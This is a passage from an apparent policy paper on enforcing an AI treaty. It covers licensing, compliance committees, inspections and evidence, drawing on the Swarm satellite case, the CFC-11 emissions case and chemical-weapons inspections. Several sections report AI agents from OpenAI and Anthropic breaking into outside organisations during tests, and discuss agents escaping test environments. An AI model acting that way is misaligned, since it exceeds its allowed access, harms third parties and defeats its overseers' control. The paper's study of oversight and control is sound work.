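This design would be a good start for AI, since a committee could ask from the first year whether each party had a licensing authority. It would be less effective than it is for chemicals, because officials can compare the exporting and importing countries' records of a chemical shipment, whereas a domestic training run leaves no record abroad. Article 4B also covers only trade, so customs checks miss an illegal factory that sells only at home. A treaty that required licenses only for exports of AI chips would likewise miss training on chips already in the country.

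### Swarm Technologies

The Outer Space Treaty leaves each state to decide how it authorises and supervises private space activities, and national laws differ in reach. According to *Authorization of Space Activities* by Aoki, Jah and Hobe, most states claim jurisdiction over activities from their territory and over their nationals' activities elsewhere, but some cover only one of the two. If a state applied an AI licensing law only to its territory, a company could avoid it by renting a data centre abroad.

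The United States had a working licensing system in April 2017, when Swarm Technologies applied to the FCC for permission to operate four experimental satellites. Each measured 10 by 10 by 2.8 centimetres, a quarter the size of a standard small satellite. The FCC refused on 12 December. Its letter, quoted in *Four Cubesats Snuck into Orbit Without Regulatory Approval, FCC Says*, said that the US military's tracking network could not easily follow such thin objects, so other spacecraft might be unable to avoid them. Swarm had proposed adding radar reflectors, but these worked only in a radio band that a small part of the tracking network used.

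Thirty-one days later, on 12 January 2018, the satellites launched from India on the rocket Swarm had planned to use. Swarm had hired an American broker, Spaceflight, which had bought space on the rocket from the commercial arm of India's space agency. According to The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* (2018), Spaceflight appears to have acted in good faith on what Swarm told it, and its president said he had always assumed people would not launch without the required approvals. Swarm then communicated with the satellites for more than a week through ground stations in the state of Georgia, which was also illegal.

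*In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (FCC, 2018) reports that Swarm admitted the launch only after the FCC had discovered it. On 7 March the FCC suspended permission it had already given for Swarm's next four satellites, which were due to launch in April. In an email to the company, *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside* (2018), Serafini explained that officials wanted to assess whether Swarm was still qualified to hold a licence. The public learned of the launch two days later from *IEEE Spectrum* magazine. Investigators also found that Swarm had carried out unlicensed tests with weather balloons and ground equipment.

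In December 2018 Swarm admitted the violations and agreed to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan. It also had to appoint a compliance director, train its staff and notify the FCC before each launch for 36 months (*FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*). The penalty was higher than the one the FCC's staff had first negotiated, but Commissioner O'Rielly thought it was still probably too small to deter anyone and expected the bad press to do more (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). By the time of the settlement, Swarm had received a new licence, and three more of its satellites had been in orbit for over two weeks. SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

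Just Security's *Rogue Satellites Launched Into Outer Space*, by a lawyer in Britain's Royal Air Force, argues that the United States did not violate the Outer Space Treaty. According to the article, the United States had a mechanism for controlling private satellites, the FCC used it properly, and Swarm launched despite the FCC's refusal. This argument is convincing if the duty is one of due diligence, at least for US conduct up to the date of the refusal.

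Wagner asks what the United States should have done after the refusal. If supervision has to be continuous, it may have had to make sure that the company did not launch anyway. The FCC knew which company wanted to launch which satellites, and a message to the broker or to the Indian space agency would probably have prevented their launch. Because a refused application is the best warning an authority can get of a possible violation, an AI treaty should require a party that refuses a training licence to tell the relevant data-centre operators, and to check on the planned starting date that the training run has not begun. These steps would take a few officials a few days, and a committee could easily verify them.

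According to Quartz's *An unauthorized satellite launch in India threatens US regulatory reform in space*, the incident also fell into a gap between the FCC, which regulates satellites, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates launches. Private companies filled part of the gap afterwards. Spaceflight said it would check its customers' licences, and the launch company Rocket Lab said it would not launch unlicensed satellites. Cloud companies could similarly check developers' licences before hosting their training runs, but this would not cover developers that own their data centres.

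*Unauthorised Private Space Activities* (Capurso, 2024) lists DISH and the Israeli company SpaceIL alongside Swarm as firms that pursued private interests against domestic rules, defeating the purpose of a licence. A forbidden AI model can be harder to detect than a satellite in orbit, because a company can keep it on its own servers without others noticing.

### Could today's authorities stop a dangerous training run?

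#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not require a licence for general-purpose models. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, and must assess and reduce the serious risks that the most powerful models pose. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to ComplianceHub, a website for compliance staff, it can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures, restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and impose fines.

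The first serious use of those powers concerns OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's at three other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said one topic of the first requests to leading developers was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

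The Act's coverage of the incidents is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over them. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round this by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

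Article 2(8) has its own exception for "testing in real world conditions". The Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial, which weakens the argument that the exception covers an agent's attack on a real company. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four possible routes for applying the Act to models that a company uses only internally, and treats the research exceptions as a particularly complex objection. Andrš also warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. Their arguments are stronger for a model that does real work for its developer, such as writing code for the next model, than for one still being tested.

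For a training run in California, the Commission could threaten the company's European sales but probably could not halt the run. For a run inside the EU, its power to order corrective measures might let it order a pause, but no one has tested that.

#### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, RAISE sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, while SB 53's deadlines vary with severity. Under SB 53, large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Neither law requires developers to get permission for training or gives officials the power to stop it.

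An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. Legislators removed a requirement for independent evaluation from SB 53 and RAISE before the texts were final, but Illinois has approved a law that makes it compulsory.

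The federal government has relied mainly on agreements with developers. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives officials access to models before release, and five leading developers have testing agreements with the Commerce Department's AI centre. But in the same month, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive shows that the government can act forcefully against a finished model under existing law, though restricting who may use a model is a lesser step than stopping its training.

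Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which is a true licence but applies late in development. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators might see a dangerous run in progress, and the limit could give officials grounds to stop it. Most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

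#### The White House Joint Commitment

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority, arrange outside evaluations, and have an independent committee of the board review reports on these controls. Under the Commitment, only the company can stop a training run. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

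Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the commitment as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. It could improve safety sooner than a statute, but it would be poor evidence that the United States was meeting a treaty duty, because other governments could not rely on it. According to the 2011 seabed opinion, the same is true of private agreements between a state and its contractor. Internal controls also depend on managers who are willing to listen to staff, and Duball notes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face incident.

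#### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, work much like a licence at release. A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. But the Measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they give officials no specific power over training. The Chinese government could probably stop a training run anyway, through other laws or informal pressure. To satisfy a compliance committee, it would have to show which official could order the stop and on what legal basis.

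### What a fine deters

The AI Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. Whether that is enough to deter a violation depends on how much the company gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to get caught.

Let g be the gain from the violation, F the fine and p the chance that the authority detects the violation and imposes the fine. A company that cares only about money will obey if

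g < p × F

If the chance of detection, p, is 50%, the expected fine is $750 million, so it deters only violations worth less than that. If p is 10%, the expected fine is $150 million. A lead of several months over a competitor could be worth far more. Deterring a gain of $3 billion when p is 50% would take a fine of $6 billion, or 12% of turnover.

These figures may overstate the fine, because 3% is the maximum and the Commission may impose less. They also leave out damage to reputation, lawsuits and the feelings of employees. Swarm's penalty was small, yet O'Rielly expected the embarrassment to deter violations. Embarrassment may be less of a deterrent to an AI company that believes it is in a race for the most valuable technology in history.

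Taking away the forbidden model does more than a modest increase in the fine. If the authority can make the company delete the model, a company that gets caught loses the gain as well as paying the fine. Leaving aside what it spent on training, it will obey if

(1 − p) × g < p × F

With the same $1.5 billion fine and a 50% chance of detection, the threat now deters gains of up to $1.5 billion, twice as much as before. At 80% detection, the limit is $6 billion, compared with $1.2 billion for the fine alone. However, the authority must act quickly, because deletion has to come before the company has used the model to build its successor or earned most of the profit. The calculation suggests that a licensing authority with a limited budget should spend first on detection and the power to stop work, and only then seek larger fines.

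### Officials who depend on the company

Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters at the White House that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into AI models because they were so complex. Officials who want to license developers have the same problem. The developer designs the tests, runs them and explains the results, and it can usually outbid the government for the engineers who could check this work.

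The Swarm case shows both the dependence and a partial remedy. Swarm maintained that its satellites were no more dangerous than others. IEEE Spectrum's *Swarm Wants You to Know Where Its Rogue Satellites Are* quotes a later company filing, which stated that the military network had tracked all four without gaps. A private tracking firm, LeoLabs, could follow them too. The FCC may therefore have been too cautious, although Swarm could not have proved that before the launch. Both sides could at least refer to measurements from someone other than Swarm. The Space Review recommended closer links between the agencies that collect data on objects in space and those that issue licences.

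An AI authority would need independent evidence of the same kind. It could obtain computing records from data centres, threat reports from intelligence agencies and test results from evaluators whom the developer does not choose. Fees can pay for some of this, just as commercial satellite operators pay the FCC application and annual fees. Evaluators posted inside the company get better access, but the government should rotate them, because after years of sharing an office with the company's engineers they may come to see risks as the engineers do.

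### The case against licensing

Critics say that licensing entrenches the largest companies, and simple arithmetic supports them if every developer needs a licence. If an application costs $20 million to prepare, that is 0.04% of annual turnover for a company with $50 billion and 10% for one with $200 million. CSIS notes that OpenAI's open support for licensing in 2023 made some people suspect that it wanted to keep smaller rivals out. Requiring licences only for the largest training runs answers most of this objection, because a company that can afford such a run can afford the application. But if more efficient methods let small companies build dangerous models cheaply, the authority has to either exempt them or impose the cost on them.

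Licensing also causes delay. The FCC took 230 days to refuse Swarm, and did so a month before the company's scheduled launch. The delay does not excuse Swarm for launching anyway, but it suggests that slow decisions tempt companies to go ahead without permission. The Space Review suggested making launches easier to rebook, so that waiting for a licence would cost less. An AI authority could similarly let applicants resell their reserved computing time, and could commit to deciding within a fixed period, say 60 days. If it misses the deadline, a dangerous run should not count as approved, though the applicant might be allowed to proceed to a first stage under strict conditions.

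Capture, in which an authority comes to serve the companies it supervises, is harder to prevent. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that match industry practice became law. This fits the critics' account, though it may only mean that legislators preferred rules they knew to be workable. A treaty can help by setting minimum licence conditions that a national authority cannot bargain away. Article 4B does not do this. The authority should also have to publish its reasons for each decision, except for genuine secrets, so that foreign governments can see what it accepted as proof of safety.

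Finally, a government can abuse its licensing power for political ends. A federal court found that the US administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and the administration could have hurt the company much more if it had been able to block its next training run. Written criteria and quick access to a court would reduce this danger, but a company could still lose months while its case was pending. Legislators could reduce the danger further by giving the decision to a body whose members the president or prime minister cannot dismiss at will.

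## Establishing what a company did

If a committee suspects that a company's work has put its government in breach of an AI treaty, it can question only that government. But the company has most of the evidence, including the training logs, the test results, and staff who know who approved what. The government knows only what the company has told it and what its own inspectors have found, which may be very little.

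The government may also want to protect the company. A leading developer pays taxes, creates jobs and perhaps supplies the armed forces, and a finding against the state would embarrass the ministry that writes the reply. Even an honest ministry can mislead a committee by passing on a company's account that the ministry cannot check.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced this problem in 2018, when scientists found that someone was producing a banned gas and no government had reported it.

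### The CFC-11 case

CFC-11 is an ozone-depleting gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, all production for such uses should have ended by 2010. Foam made before the ban still leaks the gas, which is legal, so scientists expected emissions to decline gradually.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions had risen. They had noticed that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than before. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a review by the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel, gives average emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, which was 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000) above the average for 2002–2012. The gap in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern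 hemispheres had also widened, so the source was probably in the north.

Global average concentrations of CFC-11 cannot show which country is emitting it. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed the search using two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. CFC-11 readings spiked when polluted air passed over the stations, and the spikes grew after 2012. Stations outside Asia recorded nothing similar, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The team then used weather models to trace the polluted air. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* identifies Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces as the main sources.

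Chipperfield and colleagues report that annual CFC emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 4,000 tonnes. They put eastern China's share of the global increase at 60%, plus or minus 40 percentage points, so it could be as low as 20%. Few regions have stations that can trace emissions in this way, so nobody knows where the rest came from. The measurements also could not show which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

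By then the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had already pointed to the rigid foam industry. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes how the group investigated covertly in 2018 by buying chemical samples online and testing them. It found CFC-11 in a ready-mixed ingredient for rigid foam. Chinese manufacturers had a motive to use CFC-11 because China was phasing out the legal substitute, whose price had risen. The EIA's 2021 briefing, *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*, reports that more than 85% of the companies the group surveyed confirmed using the gas. That percentage may not hold for the whole industry, which consists of many small firms.

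#### China's response

The group handed out its report at a meeting of the parties in July 2018. China's delegate denounced it as "baseless accusations against a fellow party" and complained that it damaged the reputation of the country's foam industry. Chinese officials said they had found no evidence against nine of the 19 companies the group had named, and were still investigating the rest or awaiting test results.

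The government changed its position within four months. Between August and October inspectors visited 1,172 companies, and in November China told the other parties that its system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak". China later reported that laboratory tests had confirmed illegal use at six companies (UNEP, *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system*, 2019). Officials fined them 1.4 million yuan in total, or about $200,000.

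The same account describes three secret CFC-11 plants. Officials demolished two in July 2018, one of them behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning Province, and closed the third in May 2019. At the three sites they found 42.9 tonnes of CFC-11 and about 248 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, its main raw material. A tonne of carbon tetrachloride can yield at most about 0.89 tonnes of CFC-11, so these stocks amounted to no more than 264 tonnes of CFC-11, less than 4% of the yearly increase in eastern China's emissions. The plants may have made far more over the years, but the Liaoning plant left no production records. In 2021 the EIA still thought that China's enforcement data did not explain the scale of the emissions.

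China also tightened its control of the raw material, carbon tetrachloride. It required companies that produce the chemical as a by-product to install meters, and from June 2019 it stationed officials at all 16 in two-week shifts. Ten companies that made a legal refrigerant set up a fund to pay informants between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan.

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, from 2018 to 2019. Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) that emissions from eastern China fell to 5,000 tonnes, below the level before the rise. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the episode will delay the global recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years.

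#### What the parties found

The parties never formally found that China had failed to comply. In November 2018 they adopted UNEP's *Decision XXX/3*, which does not name a country. It expresses "serious concern," asks two expert panels to investigate, and asks all parties to tell the Secretariat about "any potential deviations from compliance" that could have contributed.

Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China’s commitment to global treaty* reports that the technical panel concluded new, unreported production was the most likely explanation but did not say who was responsible. When the parties met again in November 2019, the United States asked China whether it had corrected its reported production figures. Accelerate Magazine (2019) describes a split between delegates who wanted to improve the institutions and others who wanted answers about the illegal production. On the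 last day, delegates debated at length whether to name a country, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *31st Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2019).

UNEP's *Decision XXXI/3* asks "any party" that learns it has exceeded its limit for CFC-11 to explain the circumstances without undue delay. It adopts no Implementation Committee finding about China, and mentions the committee only once, in connection with a document on ways of dealing with illegal production and trade in general. Yang concludes that China avoided "formal attribution and penalty". At the same meeting, the parties confirmed China as a member of the committee for two years.

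Uncertainty about the size of the emissions does not fully explain this outcome. China's limit for CFC-11 was zero apart from exempted uses, so even the lowest estimate of the increase, 3,000 tonnes a year, pointed to a violation. The harder problem was that the Protocol limits production and consumption, but the stations measured emissions. To infer production from emissions, a committee would have had to rule out leaks from old foam and estimate how much of the new gas was still trapped in foam. The expert panels had good evidence of new production, but no figure to put into the Protocol's formula. The seized gas would not have settled the matter either, because a party may subtract what it destroys with approved technology.

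The lenient approach can reasonably be defended because emissions returned to their old level about a year after the first publication, and a government under formal accusation might have cooperated less. But the parties never got a full account of who had made the gas and how much. A similar gap after an unapproved training run would be more serious, because other governments would need to know whether the model still existed and who had copies.

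The case also began with measurements from outside China. Emissions started to rise in 2013, but for five years the other parties learned nothing of this from official reports. The parties have since approved $400,000 to assess sites for new monitoring stations. UNEP's *Compilation of information provided by parties on illegal trade in controlled substances* (2026) lists 31 cases of illegal production or consumption that parties have reported under the 2019 decision. Governments seem more willing to report an offence when they can say they have dealt with it.

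National systems still get little outside scrutiny. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) points out that nobody independently checks whether the licensing systems that parties report meet the Protocol's requirements. The Protocol requires export licences, but only 70 of the 100 systems that the Secretariat reviewed explicitly required them.

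### How chemical weapons inspectors enter private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) access to private companies. The Convention covers civilian industry as well as armies because an ordinary chemical plant can make ingredients for weapons.

Companies report to the OPCW through a national authority in each state, which collects their data and sends a declaration to The Hague. Article VI, as quoted in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), places the duty to declare on the state, providing that "[e]ach State Party shall make annual declarations". National law obliges companies to supply the information. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, declarations of past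 activity are due within 90 days of the end of the year, and plans for the most closely controlled chemicals are due at least 90 days before the year begins.

The rules also cover many chemicals that are not known weapons ingredients. A plant must be declared if it made more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals in the previous year, with exceptions such as plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives. For a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, the threshold is 30 tonnes.

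The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, compared with 241 before the pandemic. About 130 of these were for plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. Roughly 5,000 sites worldwide are open to inspection, so the OPCW can visit about 4% of them a year, though it goes to the riskier ones more often. Inspectors give an ordinary plant five days' notice and stay for up to 24 hours. They check whether the plant's declaration is accurate and whether the plant shows signs of making chemicals on the most restricted list.

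A company cannot veto an inspection that the treaty requires. In the United States, where the constitution protects business premises from unreasonable searches, an owner may refuse consent, but the government can then get a warrant. Without a law that allows this, a state might breach the treaty because a company refused to let inspectors in.

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects trade secrets in several ways. Inspectors may ask only for the information they need, and their duty of secrecy continues after they leave the OPCW. A special commission hears disputes about leaks. The rules on access are especially detailed for "challenge inspections", which any party can demand at any site in another member state. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. If it gives less than full access,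 it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern that prompted the inspection by other means.

No state is known to have used the right to a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to invoke such rights when a great power backs the suspected violator. This reluctance would seriously weaken an AI treaty, because the two most important home states are themselves great powers.

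### Substitutes for an atmospheric trace

CFC-11 is unusually easy to detect from abroad. It has no natural source, lasts for about half a century in the atmosphere and travels on the wind, so scientists in South Korea could measure it without China's permission. An AI training run consumes electricity and gives off heat, but its product is a file of numbers that stays on the company's servers.

At full power, 100,000 H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. An outsider could hardly miss a data centre of that size, but could not tell from its heat and electricity use whether it was training a new model. Nor can the other parties learn from measuring stations abroad that a training run lacked approval.

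Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms, including inspections, in 33 arms control treaties. For AI, they propose continuous remote monitoring, with on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Their monitoring network would use data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that companies volunteer. The table adds logs from organisations that an AI agent has attacked.

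| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity data | A large data centre is running, and its approximate size | What the chips are computing |
| Chip sales and export records | Who received how many advanced chips | What the buyer does with them |
| Cloud providers' records | The customer, the number of chips and the dates | What the finished model can do |
| Readings from inside the data centre | When the chips were busy, and how busy | Whether a regulator had approved the work |
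| Logs of an organisation that an agent attacked | What the agent did there, and when | Which decision inside the developer allowed it |

The victim's logs are the closest equivalent to the plumes over Gosan, because they record the effects of the company's conduct and the company doesn't control them. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, a committee could have compared OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's records. But a forbidden training run that harms nobody outside the company leaves no such logs.

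Governments will gather some of this evidence with their own satellites and intelligence services. Several Cold War treaties prohibited the parties from interfering with each other's surveillance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such clauses in their data, all in bilateral treaties, and suggest that a multilateral AI treaty should include one.

### Who may start a case

A compliance committee that can act only after a formal accusation may wait a long time for a case. Any party to the Montreal Protocol can open a case against another, but the European Union put the CFC-11 emissions on the agenda as a general topic, which was easier than accusing China.

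Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want unusual computing activity to trigger a challenge inspection automatically. This would spare governments from making accusations, but it needs careful calibration. Suppose a system checks 500 data centres every month and wrongly flags 1% of the checks. It would produce about 60 false alarms a year, so if it also caught one real violation, only about one alarm in 61 would be genuine. An automatic alarm should therefore lead first to a confidential question with a short deadline, and to an inspection only if the answer is unsatisfactory.

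The treaty's secretariat should also be able to open a case on evidence from non-governmental sources. In 2018 a campaign group had to distribute its test results at a meeting, where the accused state could dismiss them as propaganda. A secretariat with the power to do so could have asked for the samples and had another laboratory test them. For AI, the secretariat could accept evidence from researchers, employees and rival developers, provided it checked the evidence before circulating it. Rivals have a motive to exaggerate, but they understand the technology, and China's refrigerant makers showed that law-abiding companies will pay to expose cheats.

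If an AI agent enters a state's systems, that state also needs a right to start a case. The time limit should run from the day the state learns of the intrusion, because it may learn late, as Australia did.

### The company as witness

An AI treaty could require each party to pass a law that makes developers keep specified records and answer the committee's questions, perhaps as a condition of their licence. Developers could send their answers to the national authority and the committee at the same time, so officials could comment on them but not edit them. A named executive should sign the answers, and knowingly giving a false one should be an offence under national law.

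Most legal systems give some protection to companies facing penalties. In EU competition cases, a company has to hand over existing documents but does not have to admit an infringement. In the United States, a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination, although its employees do. A committee can avoid most of these difficulties by asking for documents from the time of the event, which are usually better evidence than a statement lawyers prepared a year later.

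The company should also have a right to be heard. It could lose customers and licences because of the committee's report, and its account may contradict the government's. For example, a ministry might claim that the developer deceived it, while the developer has an email warning the ministry about the same run. The committee should hear the company and the government separately. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a developer may have good reasons not to want its government to speak for it.

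#### What a refusal implies

Companies sometimes refuse requests for information to hide wrongdoing, but they also refuse for innocent reasons, such as customers' privacy or a pending lawsuit. Suppose the committee initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a company skipped its safety tests. Suppose also that companies that skipped the tests refuse to hand over their logs twice as often as companies that ran them. A refusal then raises the chance to 33%, which is a good reason to investigate further, but a finding against the company would need stronger evidence.

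When a company refuses to hand over records, the implications for the state depend on how its government responds. If the government promptly goes to court for the records, the company's refusal should not count against the state. If the government has no power to demand them, the committee can record this as a shortfall, provided the treaty requires states to have that power. If the government has the power but declines to use it, the committee could infer that the records would have supported the suspicion, as long as some independent evidence also supports it. The treaty should state this rule explicitly, because states are more likely to accept an adverse inference if they agreed to the rule beforehand.

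The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on limited access would work well here. A government could refuse to let inspectors copy a model's weights, but it would have to offer them another way to answer their question, such as supervised tests on the company's premises.

### Handling confidential model information

An AI committee would handle more dangerous secrets than an ozone committee does. A competitor could use a developer's training methods, a criminal could use test results that describe how a model helps with cyberattacks, and anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model.

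The Montreal Protocol's confidentiality rules would not protect AI companies' information well enough. Under UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), committee members must protect information they receive in confidence. But any party may request all the information exchanged with the committee that relates to a recommendation, provided it keeps the confidential parts secret. If an AI treaty had the same rule, China and the United States could request training logs from each other's companies, so those companies would not cooperate willingly.

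The OPCW's practice of using its own sworn staff is a better starting point. Technical staff would examine the sensitive records and give the member governments only their conclusions. For many questions, the committee would need only a few facts, such as the date of a run, its total computing power and the tests that preceded it. If staff had to test the model itself, they could do so at the company's site, where the weights would stay.

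Recruiting those staff would be difficult. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An inspector who knows one developer's secrets would be valuable to another. The treaty could require a waiting period before inspectors join a developer, but few good engineers would apply unless they were paid during that time.

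Companies could also prove that they had not changed their records later. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. A developer could file a hash of its logs with the secretariat every week without revealing their contents. If a dispute arose a year later, inspectors could recalculate the hash and check whether the logs had changed. A matching hash would not prove that the logs were accurate when the company made them, so inspectors would still need to compare them with someone else's records.

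### Evaluators, cloud providers and employees

Independent evaluators can tell a committee what a model can do and whether the developer's tests were adequate. They usually depend on the developer for access and work under confidentiality agreements. The treaty should require national laws that let evaluators answer the committee despite those agreements. The committee would also need proof that the evaluators tested the version involved in the incident, because the developer may have changed the model since.

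Cloud providers' records can clear a company as well as incriminate it. Suppose a committee suspects a company of a run of 3×10²⁶ operations, and its cloud bill shows that it rented 50,000 H100 chips for 30 days. Those chips could perform at most about 1.3×10²⁶ operations in the usual 16-bit number format, or about 2.6×10²⁶ in a faster 8-bit format, so the company could not have done the suspected run on those chips alone.

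Some providers are not independent of the developer. Google trains frontier models in its own data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in developers that rent computing power from them. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that a provider's duties depend on how much it knows about the risk and how much control it has over the infrastructure. An AI treaty could also take into account the provider's financial ties to the developer, and require an outside audit of the provider's records where those ties are close.

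Employees can explain what the other records mean. They may know that managers cancelled a test, or that a harmless-sounding project name refers to a forbidden run. Tips have played a small part in recorded cases of illegal trade under the Montreal Protocol. In the 1,107 cases in UNEP's 2026 compilation, governments credited intelligence or tip-offs in 25, random checks in 253 and self-reporting in one. But customs officers can open a container at a border, whereas a training run crosses no border, so tips will probably matter more for AI until inspectors have regular access to data centres.

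Employees who speak up take a considerable risk. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could have lost valuable shares. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who warn state or federal authorities about catastrophic risks, but this does not cover warnings to an international committee. A treaty should require each party to extend such protection to people who contact the secretariat, and to cancel any private agreement that forbids them from doing so.

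An employee who reports a company may be mistaken or hold a grudge, and the secretariat may have to conceal the employee's identity from the government that has to respond. The secretariat should therefore use a tip mainly to find other evidence. If an engineer says that managers cancelled a safety test on 3 March, the secretariat can ask the government for that week's test schedule and computing records without revealing that anyone complained.

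## Measures against the state and measures against the company

When a committee finds that a state has fallen short of its obligations, the treaty's parties must decide how to respond. Nearly all the responses available to them target the government, although the parties want to change a company's conduct. Whether a response affects the company depends heavily on why the government fell short.

A state may have a suitable law but lack the capacity to apply it, because it has too few people or too little money. It may lack legal power because no statute lets its officials inspect a developer or stop a training run. Or it may be unwilling to use the officials and powers it has.

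Assistance helps most when a state lacks capacity. The home states of the leading developers are rich, so they are more likely to lack the power or the will to supervise them than the resources. The export directive of June 2026, which barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, showed how much the United States can do when it wants to. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. A government that can get a product switched off worldwide would struggle to argue that it is too weak to supervise the company.

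Lack of legal power is harder to classify, since a ministry may sincerely want a power that its parliament refuses to grant. International law treats both as organs of one state, so the parliament's refusal does not excuse the state. A committee can still allow time by setting a date, perhaps 18 months ahead, by which a law granting the power must be in force. If the state misses that date, the committee should treat it as unwilling.

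### Advice, money, plans and cautions

The Montreal Protocol's list of measures starts with assistance, including advice. An AI committee could send a government a template for a licensing statute or a method for testing whether an agent can escape its test environment. Neither affects a developer until the government adopts it.

Funding under the Montreal Protocol changed companies' conduct because much of it went to the factories. The Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays companies in developing countries to replace equipment that uses ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1999 it approved $150 million for China to close its CFC plants in stages. No treaty fund could buy a frontier developer's cooperation that way, because $150 million is little more than a day's sales for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. The same sum would pay 100 engineers $300,000 a year for five years. That would transform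 the AI regulator of a small country, but the United States or China could easily afford it without help.

A compliance plan can also include steps that the company has to take. Suppose an AI agent escaped during testing. The plan might require the ministry to obtain inspection powers by March, the developer to disconnect its test machines from the internet by April, and an inspector to try to breach that isolation by May. The committee can then check each step. A plan only to "strengthen oversight" would leave the developer free to carry on as before.

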